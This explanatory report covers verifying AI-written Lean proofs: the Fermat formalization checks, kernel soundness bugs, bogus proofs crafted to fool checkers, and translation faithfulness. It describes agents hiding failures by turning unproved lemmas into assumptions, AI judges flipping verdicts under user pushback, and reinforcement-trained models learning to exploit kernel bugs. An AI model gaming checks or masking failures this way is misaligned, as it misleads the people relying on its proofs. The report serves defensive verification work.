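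Ilin's project shows how often individual attempts can fail even when the theorem is true. The AI model Gemini DeepThink had proved a new theorem about the steady states of a charged plasma in ordinary mathematical language. Claude wrote the Lean code and made 220 submissions to Aristotle, an automated prover. Aristotle proved the submitted lemma in 111 cases, disproved it in 28 and gave no answer in 81. The disproofs showed only that Claude had proposed some false lemmas. Claude and Aristotle still finished the whole proof within ten days.

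If an attempt to formalize a theorem's proof runs out of time or money, that is weak evidence against the theorem. A disproof is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the formal statement is false. Someone then has to work out whether the original claim is also false or the Lean version misstates it.

Agents can also hide a failure by assuming what they couldn't prove. Ilin found that Claude tended to add difficult lemmas to the theorem's assumptions. After four days the theorem had 42 assumptions, and Lean accepted it. The final version has 12. Paper2Lean's agents may add assumptions after repeated failures, and in at least one case they assumed key facts that the paper proves. A reader can check an old theorem's assumptions against a textbook, but for a new theorem the author's draft may be the only thing to check them against.

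Theo formalized OpenAI's 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in graph theory, for the equivalent of $438. Anthropic says Claude formalized many of its recent new results while proving them, and seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas. Successful projects don't show how often formalizing new work fails, since people have less reason to publish abandoned attempts.

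One of Theo's other papers, by Huy Tuan Pham, had already been through peer review. While formalizing it, the agents found that one of its lemmas is false as stated, and a computer check confirmed their counterexample. The published proof uses that lemma to establish a bound on which the main theorems depend, so the proof doesn't work as written. An expert confirmed the gap. The agents couldn't find another proof of the bound, so they accepted it as an axiom and proved everything else. Their failure to prove the bound is only weak evidence that it is false, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues stress that the theorems may still be true.

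## How was the Fermat proof checked?

Prove2Me's software marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the night of 17 August by updating a database entry. Over the next two days, the Anthropic team ran Lean on the whole proof. The team then ran two checking tools that other people had written, and asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the code.

### What "proved" meant on the platform

Prove2Me had checked each card separately, which rules out a faulty step within a card but not a fault in how the cards fit together. If a bug had paired a proof with the wrong statement, or let two theorems depend on each other, every card could have shown as proved while Fermat's Last Theorem had no proof. The platform has rules against both, but its software is much newer than Lean's kernel.

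This is why Claude advised the team in the group chat that night not to announce the theorem as formalized until a recheck had passed. Before sending the message, it reasoned that it needed a precise caveat "to prevent over-claiming to colleagues". Anthropic waited 18 days before publishing.

### From 29,511 checks to one

In its message, the agent also described the planned recheck. The team would download every card again and compile it outside the platform. Each proof had to match its card and could assume only the three standard axioms and the statements of the cards it imported. The dependency graph could have no loops, and every branch had to end in a complete proof.

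The team recompiled all 29,511 cards the next morning. Passing these tests is enough in principle to verify the whole proof. The theorems at the bottom of the graph assume no other cards, so they hold. The theorems directly above them then hold too, and so on up to the top. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) had asked other Lean users how to verify a long AI-written proof. Mario Carneiro replied that separately checked files form a valid proof if someone has also checked everything they import.

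A day later the team compiled everything as a single Lean project, replacing the assumed statements with their actual proofs, so the result no longer depends on the platform's records or on anyone's argument about how the cards combine. According to Anthropic, the build fails if the project contains a `sorry` or if the final theorem relies on any axiom beyond the three standard ones. The project also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the version that the agents proved.

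*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why the axiom test matters. It presents a very short bogus proof that earned Lean's blue check marks, but the list of axioms the proof relied on included a fourth beyond Lean's three standard ones.

### Comparator and a second kernel

A build can succeed but prove something other than what it appears to prove, because Lean lets authors add notation and change the meaning of existing notation. An agent could have accidentally or deliberately written code somewhere in the roughly 60,000 files that changed what `+` or `^` means in the last one. Rute listed misleading notation among the problems the usual checks miss.

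Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, deals with this by starting from a reference file that the person checking already trusts. For the Fermat proof, the reference file imports only Mathlib and contains the statement of the theorem. The tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, describes these steps:

1. Compile the reference file and the submitted proof separately. Each runs in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the machine.
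2. Export both results as data.
3. Compare the two versions of the theorem, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. Confirm that the submitted proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. Run the entire submitted proof through Lean's kernel again, from scratch.

The last step adds protection even though the kernel had already accepted the proof during the build, because tactics are programs that can use Lean's low-level functions to record a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a replay to guard against this and against bugs in how Lean manages the kernel's records. According to the manual, the full comparator procedure is necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. A famous theorem whose proof relies on 13 million lines of unreviewed AI code also seems to be a high-risk case.

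Comparator's guarantee holds only if the reference statement is right, the sandbox works, and the kernel is correct. The person checking must also not have compiled the untrusted code on the same machine beforehand, because that code could have altered the reference file.

Anthropic's team also checked the proof with nanoda, an independent version of Lean's kernel written in a different programming language, Rust. Nanoda accepted every declaration in the proof. For a false proof to pass because of programming mistakes, both kernels would need mistakes that let it through. The team had modified nanoda slightly to make it faster. It published the changes, and Anthropic says they don't change the rules for accepting a proof.

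Nanoda also does well on tests designed to fool a kernel. The site behind Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* runs a shared set of tests on many kernels, and nanoda rejects all 97 of the invalid examples. (The site counts a crash as a rejection, so this doesn't prove that nanoda identified the fault each time.)

### Buzzard's check

Anthropic's team had run all these checks on its own work. The company also asked Buzzard to look at the proof, as he describes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled.

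Buzzard also ran comparator and wrote on Xena that "it checks out". He was well placed to judge because he had spent two years on his own formalization of the theorem. But the machine he used came from the company whose claim he was testing, so his check wasn't fully independent. It is very unlikely that the machine was rigged, and anyone could detect this by running the published code on a different one.

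Buzzard also looked for signs of cheating, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. A proof that exploits a fault in Lean would probably need unusual code, so he asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100. He read them and found that they defined a tactic that the other files used for convenience. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics that the proof needs. This search was less rigorous than comparator, since the agent could have missed something, but it checked for a different kind of problem.

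### Who else can repeat it

A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 cores and 512 GiB of memory, which is about 560 hours of work for a single core. An eight-core laptop with enough memory would need roughly three days, but no ordinary laptop has that much memory. According to Xena, the compile time is nearly 20 times Mathlib's.

Most people will therefore take someone else's word that the proof compiles, just as most mathematicians took a few experts' word that Wiles's proof was right. But checking Wiles's proof by hand requires years of training in number theory, while someone without that training could repeat the Lean check with enough skill to run the software and a day on a large computer, which cloud companies rent out by the hour.

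Checking the proof may also be possible with less computing. Much of the work in a build goes into running tactics to construct the proof objects, and the kernel can check the finished objects without repeating that work. On four threads, nanoda checks all of Mathlib in 16 minutes with 5.9 GB of memory, which a laptop can manage. Lean's official kernel takes 33.7 minutes and 9.9 GB, according to Lean Kernel Arena. If the Fermat proof needed 20 times as much time and memory as Mathlib, nanoda would take over five hours and about 120 GB. That is only a guess, and Anthropic's team needed a faster version, which suggests the guess may be too low. Comparator can start from files that someone else has compiled, and the person checking would not have to trust whoever compiled them, because the kernel checks every proof again.

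Much of the proof's length is unnecessary. Claude later estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. The 1,000-agent rerun produced a much shorter proof, which should be easier for outsiders to check.

The August proof is also hard to maintain. When the project moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repairs. The proof will probably need repairs before it compiles in a much later version of Lean.

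### Why a bad definition can't make the theorem false

None of these checks involved a person reading the code's definitions of elliptic curves, modular forms or Galois representations. According to its documentation, the project "has not been refereed as mathematics". Agents wrote those definitions and can make mistakes, but a mistake in one would not change the meaning of the final statement, which uses none of them and involves only whole numbers, addition and powers.

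A simplified version of the proof shows why this is enough. Let S be the statement that Fermat's equation has a solution, and let M be the statement that the resulting Frey curve is modular. Wiles's half of the argument shows that S implies M. Ribet's half shows that M leads to a contradiction. In Lean, the two halves combine like this:

```lean
theorem no_solution {S M : Prop}
    (wiles : S → M) (ribet : M → False) : S → False :=
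  fun s => ribet (wiles s)
```

The last line takes a supposed solution `s`, applies Wiles's half to get a proof of M, and applies Ribet's half to get a contradiction. This argument works for any M, so even if M were a badly garbled version of "the curve is modular", it would still follow that there is no solution.

A bad definition of "modular" would have made one half of the proof harder. If the agents had defined it so loosely that every curve counted, Wiles's half would have been trivial. But in Ribet's half they would have had to derive a contradiction from the supposed solution alone, which is as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem from the start. If they had defined it so strictly that no curve counted, Ribet's half would have been trivial and Wiles's half would have been the hard one. Either way, the agents probably couldn't have finished the proof.

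The two halves must use the same M. If two agents had given "modular" different meanings, the single build would fail, because Lean compares the definitions themselves and won't accept a proof about one in place of a proof about the other.

Chen and colleagues rely on the same reasoning when they let agents add intermediate theorems to any Prove2Me project without human review. If the kernel is sound, as this reasoning assumes, the only misstatements that matter are those in the statements that people approve.

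Even a one-line statement can be wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake would have come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that weakened the theorem would be more dangerous. If the statement had covered only even n, for example, the agents could have proved it and every check would have passed. Deriving Mathlib's version guards against this, because human reviewers had approved that version before the run. A reader can also check the statement in a few minutes.

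### Restricted versions of famous theorems

The argument applies only to Fermat's Last Theorem, not to the intermediate theorems used in its proof. The agents proved only restricted versions of the theorems of Ribet, Mazur and others, so the project's documentation warns against citing any of them "as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

Some of the restrictions are severe. The part of Mazur's work that the agents finished on day 5 is a statement about Frey curves, which exist only if Fermat's equation has a solution. Now that the theorem is proved, there are no Frey curves, so any statement about all of them is automatically true, including "every Frey curve is modular" and "no Frey curve is modular". The agents couldn't prove the statement that way, because they would have been assuming the theorem they were trying to prove. The proof uses the statement, but the statement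 doesn't apply to any curve that exists.

Other restrictions come from the definitions. Different equations can describe the same elliptic curve, and mathematicians treat being modular or semistable (a condition on how the curve behaves at each prime) as a property of the curve. Anthropic notes that in the project these are properties of a particular equation. That was enough for the Frey curve, which is defined by a specific equation. A mathematician who starts from a different equation for some other curve can't assume that the theorems apply.

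Buzzard is more positive about reusing such work. In a comment that Anthropic published, he said the proof's many layers show that the products of autoformalization are now "robust enough to be built upon". Each layer supported the one above it, which is some evidence that the definitions are sensible, but this shows only that they were good enough for this proof.

The published code has no comments, which also makes it harder to read a theorem's statement and definitions before reusing it. Anthropic's team removed the comments because the agents had mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping, but it did provide a guide to how strong each named result is. Claude suggested that people lead the work of adding these pieces to Mathlib and use the agents' files as a reference instead of copying them.

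## Can the proof checker be wrong or deceived?

The checks on the Fermat proof relied on Lean's kernel and on nanoda, and either program could have bugs. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several bugs in Lean's kernel that let false statements pass as theorems. Anyone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it is trusting four things:

1. The logic. Lean's rules and axioms must not lead to a contradiction.
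2. The kernel's code, which must apply those rules correctly.
3. The compiler, libraries and hardware that the kernel runs on.
4. The tools that display the result, which must show the theorem that the kernel checked.

### Is the logic sound?

Hales starts his assessment of Lean's reliability with its logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of the time: the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself if and only if it doesn't. Ernst Zermelo solved this with axioms that don't allow such a set, and Russell with type theory, in which the paradox is a syntax error. Lean uses a modern type theory, and Hales offers Werner's translations between type theory and set theory as "some reassurance" to mathematicians who are used to sets.

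Werner's paper covers one dialect of type theory, but later work by Mario Carneiro covers Lean's. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) explains that Lean's type theory is consistent exactly when the usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are consistent with the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets.

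Consistency is not enough, because a system can be free of contradictions and still prove something false about whole numbers. Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean's type theory and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements in second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem is one of these statements, so if the software works correctly, a Lean proof of the theorem means that the theorem also follows from the extended set theory. Nobody can prove the extended set theory consistent without assuming something stronger, but mathematicians have used it for decades without finding a contradiction.

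The logic is probably the safest of the four, but these results are about a mathematical description of it, which Lean's software may not match. Two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, wrote *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In it, Thomas wishes Lean had a written specification of its type theory and suggests that, at present, the type theory is whatever the kernel accepts.

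### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

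The disproof was bogus. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which anything follows, and reported the bug (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released the patched version, Lean 4.32.2, the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or one more than another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside another type, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel handles these types by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If the outer type (here, the list) had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter vanished from the auxiliary type and the kernel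 didn't check it. Someone could put an invalid expression in that parameter and use it to prove anything.

Ordinary Lean code could not exploit the bug, because the part of Lean that translates an author's code for the kernel does check that parameter. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Honest authors are therefore unlikely to have relied on the bug by accident, and de Moura mentions no earlier theorem that did. A security advisory from Openwall (2026) still recommended that organizations using Lean for security-critical work recheck their existing proofs with the patched kernel. Comparator gave no protection by itself, since it used the same kernel.

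Nanoda checked the parameter, so it did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one until its developer fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file contained an expression that the official kernel never checked and that nanoda wrongly accepted before the fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. According to Max, Kumar used the disproof to promote his new company, which relies on a different proof checker. Max also says that reviewers, including Claude, could tell that the disproof relied on a cheat.

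### Provers that look for bugs

For years, people found very few bugs of this kind in Lean. That changed, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), because AI models had become very good at finding them. Earlier in July, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1* release notes, 2026). After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find several more.

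An AI model may learn to fool the kernel, even though a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true gains nothing from doing so. AI companies can train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model each time Lean accepts one of its proofs. If the kernel accepts a bogus proof, the model gets the same reward as for a real one, and the training makes it more likely to use that trick again. In the slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura warns that agents trained this way "will exploit every shortcut."

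There is little direct evidence so far of models exploiting Lean bugs on their own. Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit one unless someone asked it to. Max points out that it isn't clear whether OpenAI was looking for all the bugs it reported, or whether some turned up because models were cheating in training. Models clearly can exploit such bugs, though, so a checking procedure shouldn't assume that they won't.

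### A bug in compiled code

The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September 2026 exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a text string, rather than the kernel. Lean can evaluate such a function by following its logical definition or by running compiled machine code. For one extremely large position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Using both results in one proof gives a contradiction, which is enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

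The compiled answer got into the proof through a tactic called `native_decide`. Normally, when a proof needs a calculation, the kernel does it by the rules of the logic, which can be slow. `native_decide` instead runs the calculation as compiled code and adds an axiom asserting that the answer is right. Anyone who accepts the proof therefore also trusts Lean's compiler and the compiled version of every function in the calculation. The added axiom exposed the bogus proof. The Fermat proof by Claude's agents relies only on the three standard axioms, so this bug cannot affect it in the same way.

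Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review method. Lean's developers took about three hours to fix the part that threatened memory safety and five days to fix the remaining mismatch.

Even a proof that avoids `native_decide` relies on compiled code, because the kernel is itself a compiled program. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) release notes describe two bugs in code the kernel depends on. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an internal counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, which an attacker could exploit to prove `False`. The other bug was in older versions of the library Lean used for arithmetic with very large numbers, which sometimes gave wrong answers. An axiom listing would show neither problem. Hardware can fail too. Max mentions Rowhammer, an attack that exploits the physics of memory chips to change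 stored data.

Tools that display theorems can mislead readers even when the software beneath them works correctly. In an example from Rute's *A better Lean checker* (2025), addition of natural numbers is redefined as multiplication, and Lean then displays the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel has correctly checked that 1 × 0 = 0, but the standard commands for printing a theorem still show a plus sign.

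### What each defence catches

Lean's users have several ways to recheck a proof, and each deals with different problems:

| Defence | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom listing | A hidden `sorry`, added axioms, `native_decide` | Kernel bugs, and theorems that never went through the kernel |
| Kernel replay | Theorems that a program recorded without a kernel check | Bugs in the kernel itself |
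| Independent kernel | Bugs in only one kernel or the software under it | Bugs that both kernels share, or a separate bug in each |
| Verified kernel | Programming mistakes in the kernel | Compiler and hardware faults |
| Sandboxed compilation | Code that tries to alter files or the checker | A bogus proof that exploits a kernel bug |

Sonny illustrates some of these differences in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* with seven tiny files that all build successfully. One contains no trick. Listing the axioms exposes the tricks in two others, and a replay exposes one that skips the kernel. The remaining three pass every automated check, including nanoda's, because the problem is a misleading definition or statement, which only a person reading the file would notice.

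Axiom listings also need some interpretation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a Lean update that added the axiom of choice to the listings for eight theorems, although their statements had not changed. This was harmless because choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

Since October 2026, Lean has had a command, `lake check`, that exports a project's finished proofs and replays them, all inside a sandbox. The exported file contains no code to run, so a person who suspects a trick can examine it safely.

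### Are two kernels enough?

Lean's developers encourage people to write new kernels. According to slides by Lean (2026), disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. De Moura draws a similar lesson from the Collatz disproof, which passed only because of two separate bugs. Needing both bugs made the disproof harder to construct, but it doesn't make errors negligible.

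Suppose each of two kernels accepts one in 1,000 bogus proofs. If their failures are independent, only one in a million bogus proofs passes both. But if the second kernel accepts half of the bogus proofs that the first accepts, one in 2,000 passes both, which is 500 times as many. The failures are unlikely to be independent, because the programmers of both kernels implement the same complicated theory and can make the same mistakes.

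In August, both Lean's official kernel and Nanoda accepted a bogus proof of `False`. The official kernel sometimes failed to determine whether an expression was a statement, and then skipped a safety check by treating it as if it weren't one instead of rejecting it. Lean's developers released the fix on 21 August, two days after Anthropic's team had compiled the whole Fermat proof. Passing both kernels before the fix would not have ruled out a proof that used this bug. Nothing suggests that the Fermat agents used it, and anyone can test this by running the published code through patched kernels.

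Some kernels also share code or design, so the 36 checkers now listed on the Lean Kernel Arena site are not all independent. Carneiro's kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types follows the official kernel's. The site's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that began as a copy of nanoda.

Even if the two kernels' failure rates were independent, they would apply only to bogus proofs picked at random. A prover that searches for bugs can try thousands of variations and submit only the one that works, so even a very rare bogus proof that passes both kernels matters. Kumar's file shows that the prover doesn't need a bug shared by both kernels, because it can combine a different bug in each.

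Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Some evidence against this came soon afterwards. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all the bugs in Selsam's first batch, and it later caught two exploits that an OpenAI agent had built from another kernel bug. But these were deliberate tests, so they don't show an independent kernel catching a false theorem that someone had presented as real.

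Paulson's main objection is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's kernel has only a few basic rules, and its developers construct inductive types and recursive functions from them outside the kernel, so a mistake in those constructions can't produce a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people whose main concern is soundness. Breitner has since written a tool for Lean that similarly rebuilds a proof's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that they follow the expected rules. The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

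### Kernels with their own proofs

A verified kernel comes with a proof that, under certain assumptions, it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Carneiro's lean4lean project has been working toward such a kernel for years, by describing Lean's type theory in Lean and proving that a kernel implements it. In August the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that trying to finish that part would have revealed the Collatz bug. Breitner reported in December that, according to rumours, AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

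*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, another verified kernel, which was ready sooner. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction can't have a model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` if the set theory is consistent. It is fast enough for everyday use and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. When Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Lean users turned to con-leche to check it.

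Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's own proof. This is less circular than it may seem, because a bug in the official kernel would undermine con-leche only if this particular proof had exploited it. An AI that finds a new bug next year can't use it in con-leche's existing proof, and other kernels can also check that proof.

The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, or Lean's supporting software. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so checking a proof with both kernels gives much better protection than using either one alone. Both kernels come with Lean 4.35, and `lake check --paranoid` runs them along with nanoda, lean4lean and the official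 kernel.

### Would people notice?

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether a bogus proof will fool both people and software. Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated Lean proof passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, and it still takes at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw could be a bug or a misleading statement. Max expects such a proof because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and those models are improving quickly.

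Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts would catch an exploit in time. Most exploits need unusual code, which is what Buzzard searched for in the Fermat proof. They also tend to fail when someone checks the same object another way. For example, the kernel accepted the invalid definition in the Collatz disproof, but when the same definition is written as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. A script could run that test on every definition in a project.

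This is less reassuring for very large proofs. Thomas worries about a small exploit hidden in a huge amount of code, since AI models can write 100 million lines. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to that size. His team is working on more compact export files and on rechecking only the parts that have changed.

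## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Kevin Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets a, b and c be zero. It compiles in Lean as a statement, but nobody can prove it. Wrong statements that can be proved are more dangerous because they pass every automated check.

### Wrong statements that Lean can prove

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the extreme value theorem, which states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.) Here are the conclusions of two Lean versions, for a function f on a set K:

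```lean
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x   -- faithful
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x   -- unfaithful
```

The faithful version requires a single point x where the function's value is at least as large as at every other point. In the other version, each point y only needs some x with a value at least as large, and x can be y itself. This second version is true of any function, and a prover would prove it in one step.

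A statement can also be provable because its hypotheses can never hold, as with statements about Frey curves. Suppose a typing error gives Fermat's Last Theorem two contradictory conditions on n:

```lean
theorem fermat_vacuous (a b c n : Nat) (h₁ : 3 ≤ n) (h₂ : n < 3) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  absurd h₂ (Nat.not_lt.mpr h₁)
```

The proof uses only the contradiction between `h₁` and `h₂`, not the powers. The problem is easy to see here, but in research mathematics the conflicting conditions may be in different definitions, thousands of lines apart. Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *Numina Fuse* an impossible hypothesis in their formalization of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. People found it only after agents had written it. One defence is to prove that at least one example satisfies all the hypotheses.

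Any hypotheses in the statement need reading too. The main Kakeya theorem assumed an estimate that the team had not proved. An axiom listing for this theorem shows only Lean's three standard axioms, because a hypothesis is part of the statement, not an axiom. The team disclosed the assumption, and the released version includes a proof of the estimate by a different team.

Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns default values where mathematicians would call the result undefined. For example, it gives a matrix that has no inverse the inverse 0. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had an AI agent translate the claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In the textbook, the claim is meant for invertible matrices. In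 Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false, though one of three expert reviewers gave it 10 out of 10.

### How much a person has to read

Few modern theorems are as quick to state as Fermat's. Someone has proposed adding the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, to Google DeepMind's public collection of open conjectures written in Lean. According to Xena, the proposed statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

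The classification of finite simple groups is another example. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem states that each one belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof. The file containing the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He writes that "by far the strongest evidence" for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's code proves it.

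This evidence is good against errors that leave a group off the list but weak against errors that let extra groups in. Suppose the library's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and Axiom's system couldn't have proved it. If a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove. In the worst case, a family could be defined so broadly that it covered every finite simple group, which would make the theorem trivial.

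Reviewers should therefore check most carefully for definitions that are too broad. Proving that each sporadic group in the library has the right number of elements would also help, since mathematicians know the sizes of all 26.

The Hodge conjecture has no known proof, so nobody can use one as evidence that the formal statement is right. If an AI system produced a short proof of the formal version, it would be natural to first suspect a mistake in the statement's 10,000 lines. People who set open problems for AI systems need to check the formal statements beforehand, when they have the least evidence about whether these are right.

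### How often AI systems get statements wrong

When Chen and colleagues explain why Prove2Me relies on people to approve statements, they cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful. That figure comes from Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. Their system sampled many solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, translated the problem and each candidate answer into Lean, and looked for a proof. It found one for 28% of the problems. Many of the proofs established something true but irrelevant, or an identity of the form X = X. (To state that a sum comes to 12, a careless translator can write 12 = 12.)

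The unfaithful proofs often supported wrong answers. When most of the sampled solutions reached answers that Lean had proved, the best-supported proved answer was correct 96% of the time, but when few did, it was correct only 20% of the time.

The 43% figure is a poor guide to current systems, though. The translator was a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a single annotator audited 45 examples.

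Zhang and colleagues tested larger models on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and AI judges gave it at least 9 out of 10. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the two older systems in the table, and both had to agree. GPT-5.2 alone judged the two newer models.

| System | Compiled | Accepted by judges | Rejections that were real errors |
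|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with Lean and search tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

People reviewed the agent's rejections, and newer AI models reviewed the others. By these counts, the newer models made far fewer mistakes. Their true number of mistakes could be higher, because nobody reviewed their translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the AI review had missed about one error in six when tested against human labels. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

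When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages, it produced many more translations that compiled, but also more that were unfaithful. Without tools, 54 of its translations compiled and the judges accepted 45. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps changing a statement until Lean accepts it can easily change its meaning.

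### When the judges become the problem

A fallible judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them along with 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them along with 99 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct. A person following up the rejections would then spend nearly all their time on false alarms, and one unfaithful statement would still get through.

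AI judges can also reverse their verdicts. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a mechanical test for bad formal statements. If a problem has one answer but Lean can prove the formal version with two different answers, the formal version is probably wrong. This test and related ones flagged 225 statements. Two AI judges both called 17 of them faithful, but both reversed all 17 verdicts when the researchers pointed out that Lean accepted two answers. The judges had either missed 17 errors or changed their verdicts only because a user disagreed, and either is a reason not to rely on the original verdicts.

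Human reviewers sometimes disagree too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. One disagreement was over whether a statement must mention a property that Lean's types already guarantee.

AI judges did most of the checking for the 26 textbooks in the ATLAS library. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) recounts that the experts who inspected one book for the library's creators had agreed with the judges, but Lean users who looked at other books were much more critical. Jack McCarthy examined a book with a reported success rate of 56% and couldn't find one target statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib.

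Wang and colleagues had people check every target theorem in the main test of their textbook system, and the reviewers found nothing to correct. The team regards this human audit as the only real test of faithfulness, since an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the statement. But the team arranged the audit of its own work, and the ATLAS episode suggests that outside readers are worth having.

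### Reading the Lean back into ordinary mathematics

On Prove2Me, people have to approve only a project's main statements. The captain, who starts the mission, has an agent draft the main goal, the definitions it needs and the milestones. The captain must then confirm each statement individually before the platform publishes them, and a moderator reviews the mission.

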